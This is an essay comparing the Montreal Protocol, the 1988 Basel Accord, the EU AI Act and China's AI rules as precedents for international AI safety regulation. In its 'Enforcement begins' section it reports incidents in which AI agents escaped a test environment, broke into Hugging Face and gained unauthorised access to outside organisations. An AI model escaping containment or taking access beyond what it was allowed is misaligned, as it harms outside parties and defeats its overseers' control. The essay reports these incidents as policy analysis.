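Developing countries used few CFCs, but their demand was growing. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90 per cent of the chemicals. The treaty let developing countries increase their use up to a set level for ten years, then gave them another ten to halve it. But they still had to pay for a problem they had barely caused. In 1990 the richer countries agreed to cover their costs through a Multilateral Fund, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007,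 according to Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*.

The parties also tightened the limits repeatedly. At the London meeting that created the fund, they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and by 1998 they had adjusted or amended the treaty seven times. Each step weakened the opposition to the next. ICI, which had helped turn the British government against controls, came to see the substitutes as a business opportunity. Many American companies later supported limits on HFCs, newer substitutes that do not damage ozone but warm the climate. Courthouse News reported that industry groups, environmentalists, and both Republican and Democratic politicians backed the law that allowed the EPA to phase down HFCs.

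Kyoto had no comparable way to become stricter. Its limits lasted only five years, after which governments had to negotiate new ones, whereas Montreal's cuts were permanent.

### Turning the outsider's advantage into a cost

No world government can make a country sign a treaty or keep to it. Barrett therefore studies self-enforcing treaties, which each country would rather join and obey than abandon, given what the others do. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), he proved that only a "small" number of countries in a prisoner's dilemma can sustain full cooperation this way. The maximum depends on the problem, and ranges from fewer than three countries to at least 200.

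Trade usually makes cooperation harder. If some countries restrict CFCs, production can move to countries that don't, which Barrett calls leakage. Leakage reduces what the treaty's members achieve and rewards countries that stay out, as the racing objection predicts for AI.

The Montreal Protocol reversed this incentive by banning members from trading CFCs and products containing them with non-members. A country that stayed out could still make refrigerators that used CFCs, but it could not sell them to members. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* notes that such a country's market shrank as more countries joined.

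In 2016, Barrett formalised the effect of banning trade between members and non-members, and lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out the payoffs. A country that joins bears the cost of its own cuts and loses trade with all non-members, while one that stays out avoids that cost but loses trade with every member.

Suppose there are 100 other countries. Cutting CFCs costs a country 10 more than it gains from its own cuts, and it loses 0.25 for each country it can no longer trade with.

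| Other countries that have joined | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 + (40 × 0.25) = 20 | 60 × 0.25 = 15 |
| 70 | 10 + (30 × 0.25) = 17.5 | 70 × 0.25 = 17.5 |
| 80 | 10 + (20 × 0.25) = 15 | 80 × 0.25 = 20 |

The tipping point is 70 members, above which the country does better inside the agreement than outside. Each new member then makes joining more attractive to the rest. A trade ban can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game with many players, but it does not guarantee that countries will cooperate. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) finds more generally that using trade to enforce cooperation creates, at best, a game in which countries must still coordinate.

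Two things helped countries past the tipping point. Some of the largest users of CFCs, above all the United States, wanted to cut them anyway, so the treaty had willing members from the start. The Multilateral Fund reduced the cost of joining for poorer countries. In the example, a payment of 5 would lower the tipping point from 70 members to 60.

The threat also had to be believable, because a trade ban hurts the countries that impose it. Barrett argues that members had a selfish reason to impose the ban, since it would stop production from moving to their competitors. They never had to carry out the threat. They had also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them, such as electronic circuits, but experts advised that this wasn't feasible.

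A climate treaty would need that kind of ban, because producers burn fossil fuels to make almost everything and inspecting the finished goods does not reveal how much they burned. Kyoto had no trade sanctions. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall later, with an extra 30 per cent, but it could demand an easier target for the next period or fail again. Canada's emissions were about 30 per cent above its target in 2005, and its government gave up trying to meet the target.

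Compliance with the Montreal Protocol has been very good but not perfect. Scientists measuring the atmosphere noticed an unexpected rise in CFC-11, a banned chemical, and The Daily Climate's *Ozone and alcohol* describes how the clues pointed to factories in China. Scientists could detect cheating without needing any government's permission, but investigators then had to find out who was responsible.

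### How far AI resembles CFCs

Frontier AI resembles CFCs most closely in industry structure. Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated CFC production, and a few lead in frontier AI. The supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated, a point Belfield emphasises in proposing an AI treaty. Regulators have few companies to watch, and those companies do not all have the same interests. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for alliances between "the green and the greedy", meaning environmentalists and the companies that would gain from a rule. Governments with large markets can also impose conditions on outsiders, which is part of the reasoning behind the European Union's AI Act.

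The harm from AI is much harder to measure than the harm from ozone loss. Richard Benedick (2005), who led the American negotiators, told the Senate that the Montreal Protocol imposed real costs to prevent dangers that scientists had predicted but not yet proved, so governments do not always wait for certainty. But in 1987 the EPA could convert a given loss of ozone into a number of cancers and then into dollars, whereas nobody has a comparable way to convert an increase in AI capability into a probability of losing control of AI.

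Powerful general-purpose AI models also have no obvious substitute. Refrigerators kept food just as cold with a new coolant, and the coolant was a small part of their price. A company told not to build a powerful general-purpose model might offer several narrower systems instead. These could be enough for a hospital or a bank, but not for a customer who wanted the general model because it could do almost anything.

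The most important difference is military. Armed forces used CFCs and related chemicals, but no country could defeat another by making more of them. A government that expects AI to decide future wars would add the risk of defeat to the cost of accepting limits. In the example above, a trade ban can make membership worthwhile only if the net cost of joining is below 25. Above that, a country stays out even when all 100 others have joined.

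## The 1988 Basel Accord on bank capital

In the early 1980s American banks argued, as many AI companies do now, that stricter safety rules at home would make them lose business to a foreign rival, in their case Japan. Congress tightened the rules anyway and told American officials to persuade other countries to do the same. This led to the Basel Accord of 1988, in which bank regulators from 12 countries agreed on how much of its own money an international bank must hold against losses.

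### How bank capital works

A bank's capital is the money that belongs to its shareholders, mainly what they paid for their shares and the profits the bank has kept. Suppose a bank lends $100 million, of which $92 million comes from depositors and $8 million from shareholders. Borrowers can default on $8 million before the depositors' money is at risk. If only $2 million had come from shareholders, a loss of $3 million would ruin the bank.

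Governments have a selfish reason to care about bank capital, because they usually pay to rescue failing banks. Oatley points out in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* that these rescues also encourage banks to take reckless risks. A bank keeps the high interest on a risky loan if the borrower repays it, and the public bears much of the loss if the borrower doesn't. Requiring a minimum level of capital puts more of the shareholders' money at stake.

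Capital makes lending more expensive because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors. In January 1987, American banks had to hold at least 6 per cent of their assets as capital, and Japanese banks only about 2 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain, US chart regulations to ease risks in global banking*. If the gap between the two returns is 10 percentage points, the $6 million of capital behind an American bank's $100 million loan costs an extra $600,000 a year, and the $2 million behind a Japanese bank's loan of the same size costs an extra $200,000. The Japanese bank could charge 0.4 percentage points less interest and be just as profitable.

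The Basle Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted loans by the end of 1992. Safer loans had lower weights, so they needed less capital. A bank with three kinds of loan would calculate its requirement as follows.

| Borrower | Amount lent | Risk weight | Weighted amount | Capital required (8%) |
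|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | $100m | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Home buyers with mortgages | $100m | 50% | $50m | $4m |
| Companies | $100m | 100% | $100m | $8m |
| **Total** | **$300m** | | **$150m** | **$12m** |

At least half of the $12 million had to be core capital, meaning shares and published reserves. The rest could take weaker forms, such as long-term debt that the bank would repay only after paying its other creditors. *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (Tamura, 2005) quotes the committee's chairman, Peter Cooke, as saying that its members set the 8 per cent figure "by the seat of the pants". It was close to what the better-capitalised banks already held.

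### Congress and the debt crisis

After Mexico defaulted in 1982, other Latin American countries also became unable to pay their debts. The nine largest American banks had lent Mexico, Argentina and Brazil the equivalent of 140 per cent of the banks' capital, so a complete default would have made them insolvent. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) planned to lend the debtors enough to keep up their payments, and asked the United States for $8.4 billion towards the cost.

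Members of Congress risked a banking collapse if they refused, but voters could accuse them of spending public money to rescue banks from their own bad loans if they agreed. They approved the money but demanded higher capital requirements in return. The banks replied that they were already losing customers to Japanese competitors with much less capital, and that a stricter American rule would make this worse.

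Congress gave something to both sides in a 1983 law, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*. The law required American regulators to set minimum levels of capital for banks. It also required the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen their banks' capital. Oatley writes that Congress made higher American requirements depend on an international agreement, but the law contains no such condition.

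In practice, regulators found it hard to go further alone. In January 1986 they proposed a new risk-based capital requirement, and American banks protested that it would put them at a disadvantage. Tamura reports that the regulators then decided the plan was politically feasible only if other countries took similar measures.

### Pressure on Japan

The obvious place to negotiate was the Basel Committee, which central banks had created in 1974 after the failure of a small German bank caused losses around the world. But *Faulty Basel* (Levinson 2010) explains that the committee's talks had stalled because no country was eager to impose costs on its own banks. The Americans therefore approached the Bank of England, which was also worried about Japanese competition and wanted an alternative to a European standard it disliked.

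The UK and US announced on 8 January 1987 that they had agreed to measure capital in the same way and apply a common minimum to all banks in both countries. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) expressed the hope that others, "notably Japan", would follow. Japanese banks made more than a third of the world's international loans, and they depended on New York and London for this business. According to Tamura, they took the agreement as a real threat to shut them out of both cities.

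In *Redistributive Cooperation*, Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue that the United States used its power in financial markets to remove the status quo as an option. An example with invented payoffs shows why this matters.

| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Each country keeps its own rules | 5 | 10 |
| Both adopt a common rule | 8 | 6 |
| Japan refuses and its banks lose access to New York and London | 6 | 2 |

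Japan's payoff is 10 if it keeps its own rules and 6 if it adopts a common one. Once the United States and Britain rule out the first option, Japan must either adopt the common rule or have its banks excluded, which is worth only 2, so it joins. The threat is believable because the United States would rather exclude Japanese banks than return to the old arrangement. Japan ends up worse off than it began, and the combined payoff to Japan and the United States falls from 15 to 14. Oatley and Nabors call this kind of agreement "redistributive cooperation". The trade ban in the Montreal Protocol also penalized countries that stayed out, but its members gained a safer ozone layer.

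Japan still had some bargaining power, because a rule that left out the world's largest banks would have been of little use. Its banks held shares that had risen greatly in value, and Japan's Ministry of Finance insisted that these unrealised gains count as capital. In June 1987, ministry officials showed an American delegation that the proposed formula made Japanese banks look weak, although the credit rating agency Moody's had given nine of them its top rating and had downgraded many large American banks. Japanese banks wanted to count 70 per cent of the gains, but that September the three countries settled on 45 per cent.

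### Redistribution or shared stability?

According to Oatley and Nabors, American politicians wanted to show voters that they were tough on banks without making American banks less competitive, so they used the Accord to shift part of the cost onto Japanese banks. Oatley and Nabors conclude that the Accord offered no joint gains.

The three-loan example shows how the Accord could burden Japanese banks more than American ones. A Japanese bank with capital worth 2 per cent of its $300 million in assets would have had $6 million, and would have needed to double it to meet the Accord's requirement of $12 million. An American bank at 6 per cent would already have had $18 million. The comparison is rough, because countries defined capital differently and American regulators planned to keep their old ratios alongside the new one.

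*Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (Kapstein, 1989) puts more emphasis on a shared interest in stability. National rules had become largely ineffective for monitoring banks because the banks had developed new financial instruments. Governments began to negotiate as they learned more about the risks. Each regulator wanted its country's banks to be both safe and competitive. A common rule made both easier to achieve and gave each country some protection against the failure of a foreign bank.

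The 1983 law and the focus on Japan support Oatley and Nabors's account of why the United States acted. Their claim that the Accord produced no joint gains is harder to defend. Tamura found that Japan's Ministry of Finance also wanted Japanese banks to hold more capital, but the banks had not complied with its 1986 guidelines. The ministry used foreign pressure to overcome their resistance, and in 1992 it secured a law that made capital requirements binding. The Accord therefore served Japanese regulators even where it imposed costs on Japanese banks.

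The accord also spread far beyond the countries that negotiated it. Quillin notes that more than 100 countries had adopted it by the late 1990s, although nobody enforced it. A plan to take business from Japan can't easily explain this. Some of these countries may only have wanted their banks to look sound to foreign investors, but that benefited them too.

Oatley's strongest reply is that stability did not require a common rule, because each government could have made its own banks safe. In principle they could have, but when American regulators tried to raise their requirements alone in 1986, the banks' fear of losing business stopped them. A common rule can therefore make a country safer if its politicians would not otherwise have accepted a strict rule.

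### Who gained?

If the Accord was meant to take business from Japanese banks, investors did not expect it to succeed. Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, estimated that it made shareholders in Japanese banks 31.63 per cent richer, and found no significant effect on shareholders in other countries' banks. He concluded that Japanese banks had kept their price advantage. *The wealth effects of the risk based capital requirement in banking* found that the shares of large banks generally fell when the committee announced its plans, and that banks short of capital lost the most. The two results are hard to reconcile fully, but neither suggests that American banks gained much at Japan's expense.

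Share prices reflect only what investors expected, and in the late 1980s many expected the Tokyo stock market to keep rising. A continued rise would have made the 45 per cent concession very valuable. Instead, the Nikkei index of Japanese shares fell from almost 40,000 at the end of 1989 to around 19,000 for much of the early 1990s. Tamura cites 1991 estimates by the investment bank Salomon Brothers for 11 large Japanese banks. Their capital would average 8.39 per cent of weighted assets with the index at 24,500, but 7.40 per cent, which was below the minimum, with the index at 18,500.

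Ito and Sasaki (2002), in *Impacts of the Basle Capital Standard on Japanese Banks' Behavior*, found that between 1990 and 1993 the banks with less capital tended to issue more of the debt that counted towards the requirement and to cut their lending. The Accord did eventually restrain Japanese banks, but largely because of a crash that the negotiators had not foreseen, so American strategy does not deserve the credit.

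The evidence on American banks is more relevant to the racing objection. They accepted an international safety rule, and Wagster detected no significant loss to their shareholders. This counts against the claim that a safety rule must damage the competitiveness of the country that promotes it. It does not prove that the rule cost the banks nothing, and they might have suffered more if the United States had acted alone.

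### Less measured risk, but not less real risk

Banks soon found ways to satisfy the rule without becoming safer. The Accord gave almost every company loan the same weight, so a bank needed $8 million of capital to lend $100 million, whether to the safest corporations or to heavily indebted start-ups. If the bank expected to lose $200,000 on the corporations and $4 million on the start-ups, moving its money to the start-ups would raise its expected losses twentyfold without changing its capital requirement. The bank had a reason to make the switch because the start-ups would pay higher interest.

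Banks could also bundle loans into securities and move them off their books, which reduced the capital they needed. Oatley explains that only high-quality loans were cheap to repackage, so the loans that remained were riskier on average. He cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the securities used to reduce capital requirements were worth more than 25 per cent of the total assets of the ten largest American banks, and close to 50 per cent at some banks.

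A common rule can also spread a mistake to many countries at once. The committee approved a revised accord, Basel II, in 2004 after six years of work. Levinson argues that its low capital requirements for mortgages left banks in many countries unprepared when house prices collapsed before the financial crisis of 2008. He also says governments put off reforms while they waited for an international agreement. AI safety rules could fail in a similar way if they relied on a fixed measure, such as the computing power used to train a model. Developers would have reason to find ways to stay below the threshold, and governments might need years to agree on a better measure.

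The Accord also could not stop a government from helping its own banks evade it. As Japanese banks ran short of capital, their regulators changed accounting rules to make the ratios look better. A 1998 Japanese law on revaluing land gave the banks more capital on paper. *Revisiting the Level Playing Field* (Allen and Chakraborty, 2007) compares this departure from the common rules to an infusion of capital. Other countries could see these changes, but the Accord gave them no means of punishing Japan.

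### Does any state have this power over AI?

The pressure on Japan worked because its banks needed to do business in New York and London, where American and British regulators could set conditions. The United States comes closest to having similar leverage in AI. It has many of the leading developers, and its allies make much of the equipment needed to produce advanced chips. It could probably impose safety standards on companies in smaller countries that depend on its chips or its customers. The European Union also has a market that foreign developers want to enter, but less control over the supply of chips.

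Getting China to accept a common AI safety rule would be much harder than getting Japan to accept the Basel Accord. Chinese developers have a large market at home, so losing American customers would hurt them less than losing New York and London would have hurt Japanese banks. They can also publish a model's weights for people abroad to download, whereas a bank needs permission to open a branch abroad. Japan had another reason to compromise that China lacks, because it was an American ally that relied on the United States for its defence. China might also see a common safety rule as an attempt to keep it behind.

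Access to chips might give the United States more influence over China than access to customers, but only if China could gain something by complying. Japanese banks could stay in New York if they met the new capital standard. If the United States withholds its best chips no matter how carefully Chinese companies test their models, the restrictions give those companies no reason to test more carefully. To use chips as it used access to New York, the United States would have to offer to sell them to a rival that followed the rules, which would help that rival build more capable AI.

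## The European Union's AI Act

American and British regulators could press Japan over bank capital because Japanese banks needed access to New York and London. The European Union has similar leverage through its market of about 450 million people. Any company that offers AI there must follow the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, even if it is based in California or Beijing.

European politicians promoted the Act partly as an economic strategy. They hoped common rules would help companies sell across the continent, lead more customers to trust AI, and spread to other countries. The EU has since postponed some of the Act's most demanding duties, arguing they would cost too much to apply on time, but has begun to enforce others.

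### One rulebook instead of 27

The EU adopted the Act under its treaty power to harmonise national laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists a better-functioning internal market first among the Act's original aims in its preamble, followed by wider use of trustworthy AI and the protection of health, safety and rights.

Suppose each of the 27 member countries had written its own AI law, and a start-up had to spend €50,000 adapting its product to each law. Selling everywhere in the EU would cost it €1.35 million, so a common law that cost €500,000 to follow would save it €850,000. But a start-up that sold in only three countries would pay €500,000 instead of €150,000. The saving also depends on how many governments would have written their own laws.

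Most of the Act regulates uses of AI according to the harm they could do.

| Category | Examples | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Harmful manipulation, unfair scoring of people | No sale or use | February 2025 |
| High risk | Screening job applicants, safety components of medical devices | Risk management, records, human oversight, accuracy and security | December 2027 or August 2028, after the delay |
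| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or seeing its output | August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No specific duties | None |

General-purpose models fit none of these categories because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants, so the Act places separate duties on their developers. Guidelines described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* cover models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 calculations to train. Developers must document how a model works, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

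The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks and help with biological or nuclear weapons among the systemic risks.

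### The Brussels effect

Being based abroad gives a company no advantage within Europe, since it must follow the same rules as its European competitors to sell there. European politicians also hoped to influence AI rules elsewhere. In 2019 Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, and Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, called for an AI law modelled on the EU's data protection rules, which companies and governments around the world had copied.

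*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) explains how the EU can set standards for other countries without negotiating with them. This requires a market too large for companies to abandon and a regulator with the skill to enforce strict rules and the will to write them. The rules must also target something that cannot easily move, such as consumers, rather than capital. Companies must find it cheaper to follow the strict rules everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe.

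Suppose a company earns €100 million in the EU and €300 million elsewhere. A version of its product that meets EU rules costs €20 million to develop. If the company also sold that version outside the EU, it would lose €10 million because some customers there would prefer fewer restrictions. It could avoid this loss by maintaining a second version for them.

| Company's choice | Earnings if a second version costs €25m | Earnings if a second version costs €5m |
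|---|---|---|
| Sell the EU version everywhere | €370m | €370m |
| Sell two versions | €355m | €375m |
| Leave the EU | €300m | €300m |

European rules spread when a company finds it too expensive to make a separate version of its product for other markets. Otherwise, the company follows the rules only in Europe. It stays in the EU either way, because the market is worth far more than the cost of compliance.

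In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied this theory to a draft of the Act. They expected companies to adopt European standards abroad for medical devices, some software for managing workers and certain legal technology. They thought this less likely for credit scoring and many government systems, whose markets are more regional. The high-risk rules would cover only an estimated 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. They also expected some foreign governments to copy the Act, and thought China more likely to do so than the United States.

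Developers of general-purpose models might have the strongest reason to use one standard, because training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive. But they can add a label or block a feature for European users alone, and they can launch a model elsewhere while they finish the European paperwork. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold point out that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. They think a Brussels effect is unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments treat AI as a matter of security and industrial policy. Governments had no comparable rivalry over chargers when Apple switched worldwide to the USB-C charger required by EU law.

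Foreign governments may resent the EU's influence even when they follow its rules. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) accepts that European privacy standards spread abroad but argues that the EU used market access to impose them on people who had no vote. ITIF is an American think tank that receives money from technology companies. Its criticism still supports Bradford's claim that access to a large market can change other countries' laws.

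### Who signed the code

In July 2025, independent experts published a voluntary code of practice that developers could use to show they met the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

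A company that refuses to sign must still obey the law. The Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Meta accepted the extra scrutiny and stayed in the European market, as the theory predicts for a market that large.

The signatures are weaker evidence that European rules changed what companies do elsewhere. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already published their own safety policies, so following parts of the code meant continuing what they were already doing. Several signatories also faced similar duties under American state laws by 2026, which makes the EU's separate influence hard to measure.

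### National champions and the fear of falling behind

Two of the EU's largest governments had tried to protect their own AI companies before the Act was final. In November 2023 France and Germany, joined by Italy, opposed binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. They proposed codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties. Mistral, a French start-up founded that spring, and Germany's Aleph Alpha had both argued against strict rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral. Politicians could also expect to get credit sooner for jobs at such companies than for accidents that a safety rule prevented.

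The three governments won a compromise. The duties stayed binding, but the heaviest applied only to models with systemic risk, and developers of most open-source models were exempt from some of the paperwork. Lancieri and colleagues say that Mistral partly captured European regulation, meaning that it bent the rules towards its private interests. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, which embarrassed politicians who had defended the company as a European alternative to American technology.

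The pressure grew after September 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's weak competitiveness. He criticised the burden of the EU's many technology laws but also blamed scarce capital, expensive energy and barriers between national markets. His findings therefore supported a single European rulebook but raised doubts about how strict it should be. A year later he called for a pause in the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems until the EU better understood their drawbacks. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had already asked for a two-year delay.

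The United States objected too. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That August President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules discriminated against American companies. But American officials complained mostly about European laws on online platforms and digital markets, and European companies had their own reasons for seeking a delay to the AI Act. American pressure may have strengthened the companies' case, but it is hard to say by how much.

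### The Omnibus

The European Commission proposed amendments to the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025). The final version took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties for high-risk AI were due to begin, and postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

The preamble's explanation was that delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance "heavier than expected". This is plausible, because a manufacturer that must prove its system is accurate enough needs to know which tests the regulator will accept. Without a standard, it may pay for the wrong ones.

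The Omnibus also made changes that late standards do not explain. It exempted AI in machinery from most of the Act and moved the safety requirements into the EU's machinery law, which the Commission must update by August 2028. It extended concessions for small businesses to somewhat larger ones. It also weakened a duty to train staff, so companies must now support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. The preamble's stated reason for these changes was the need to cut duplication and administrative costs.

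The EU strengthened other parts of the law at the same time. It gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, more power over AI systems whose developers also make the underlying model. It also banned AI that creates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban began on 2 December 2026 and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

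### Enforcement begins

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not change that date. The AI Office can now demand documents, inspect a model and its source code, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3 per cent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

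The office used its powers within a month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office asked developers of advanced models about their security, outside testing and monitoring. It also questioned more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among those the Commission contacted.

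Two incidents that summer made the questions more urgent. OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies volunteered documents but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

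Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases, because it exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules would apply if a model escaped from testing and affected the EU market. If courts reject that reading, the EU could regulate a model's release but not the experiments in which its developer might first lose control of it.

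Even clear rules are hard to enforce when the regulator depends on companies to report their own failures. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which of them had affected Europe and which models had caused them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had received incident reports but had sometimes learned of cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

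By early December the Commission had not announced a fine against a developer under these powers or ordered anyone to withdraw a model. Virkkunen said that information requests always came first and that investigations could follow. The AI Office is short of specialists. Christoph cites a recommendation by the campaign group Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

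The incidents also renewed interest in rules that reach beyond Europe. On 1 December Hungary's technology minister urged the EU to initiate a global AI safety agreement, and his French counterpart said that Europe should help to shape safety rules (UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*). Germany's digital minister stressed the need to catch up with the leading developers. A global agreement could serve both safety and competitiveness by holding Europe's foreign competitors to similar standards.

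### Costs, investment and trust

Nobody has yet measured the full cost of the high-risk duties, because the duties have not taken effect. In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance, for a total of 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. The Commission had an interest in a low estimate because it was proposing the law.

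ITIF's Center for Data Innovation estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study objected that the Center had applied an extra cost of 17 per cent to all AI spending. That figure was meant for high-risk systems made by companies with no existing safety procedures. If high-risk systems make up 5 to 15 per cent of the market, the extra cost would add about 0.9 to 2.6 per cent to total AI spending. None of these estimates includes the cost of the later duties for general-purpose models or of waiting for missing standards.

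The evidence on investment is no clearer. American AI companies attracted far more private money than European ones before the Act existed, so the gap alone does not show that the law drove investors away. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after its duties as a developer under the Act began, but one company's success does not prove that the Act is harmless, because investors may have avoided smaller companies that could not afford lawyers.

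The promised gain in trust is also unproven. The Commission says the Act gives people and businesses more confidence in AI, but the Commission proposed the law. Safety checks are unlikely to persuade a hospital to buy more AI when developers do not yet have to carry them out. The Omnibus therefore postponed both the Act's costs and the main test of its economic case. It also penalised companies that had prepared early, since competitors can now sell high-risk systems for longer without meeting the same standard.

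### Whose costs the EU cut

The EU cut back regulation once its leaders believed it was hurting the economy, but only selectively. The high-risk duties affect many European manufacturers, banks and software companies, which can lobby their own governments. The heaviest duties for general-purpose models fall mainly on American companies. European governments have less to lose by enforcing these duties, and the summer's incidents gave them a stronger reason to do so. Similarly, in the Basel Accord, American politicians preferred a safety rule that placed much of its cost on foreign banks.

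A less cynical explanation is that developers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice to follow, while companies with high-risk systems were still waiting for standards. That explanation would look much weaker if the standards are ready by December 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again. A large fine against an American developer would test the other half of the argument, because the United States could retaliate against European exporters that have nothing to do with AI.

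## China's domestic AI rules

China's first AI rules took effect in March 2022, more than two years before the European Union's AI Act entered into force. China has issued separate rules for each kind of service that worried its officials, rather than one law for most uses of AI as the EU did. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also controls what people publish and read online.

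In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) traced the early rules to the events and debates that produced them. He concluded that their overriding aim was to make AI serve the Communist Party, above all by protecting its control of information and the political stability that depends on it. Officials also wanted to limit harm to people in China and to help the country lead the world in AI. Being a model for other regulators was only a "nice-to-have".

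### News feeds and deepfakes

In 2017 the Chinese Communist Party turned against the news apps of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, because their algorithms chose what each user saw, which threatened the Party's ability to set the public agenda. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms therefore require platforms to promote "mainstream value orientations" and to adjust their lists of trending topics by hand. Companies must also register any algorithm that could sway public opinion, disclose its training data and assess its security. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app.

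The same rules contain protections that have little to do with censorship. After journalists and academics described how algorithms pushed food delivery workers into dangerous schedules, regulators responded with safeguards for the workers. The rules also give users the right to turn off personalised recommendations, and bar companies from using algorithms to encourage addiction or set excessive price differences between customers.

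Face-swapping videos prompted the next set of rules, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Since January 2023, companies that offer "deep synthesis", an official term for AI-generated or AI-altered media, must label content that could mislead the public. They must also check users' real names and tell users to get consent before editing someone else's personal information. Politics shaped these rules too. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* notes that they forbid synthetic content that harms the "nation's image".

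Separate labelling rules took effect in September 2025. They require AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry a label people can notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label. The labels help people avoid fraud and help censors trace rumours to their source.

### How the 2023 draft became weaker

ChatGPT was released five days after the CAC finished the deep synthesis rules. In April 2023 the agency published draft rules for generative AI in general, and the final version took effect that August. Sun and Zeng compared the two texts in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*.

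| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Take steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Illegal content | Prevent the model from producing it again within three months | Stop producing it, remove it and report it |
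| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No such ban |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, suspension or closure | Suspension, with fines only under other laws |
| Research and internal use | Unclear | Exempt if the public in China has no access |

No developer could have met the draft's accuracy standard. A chatbot that answered a million questions a day with 99 per cent accuracy would have broken the rule 10,000 times a day. The International Bar Association's *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions on Generative AI Services* attributes the removal of this requirement to criticism of the draft.

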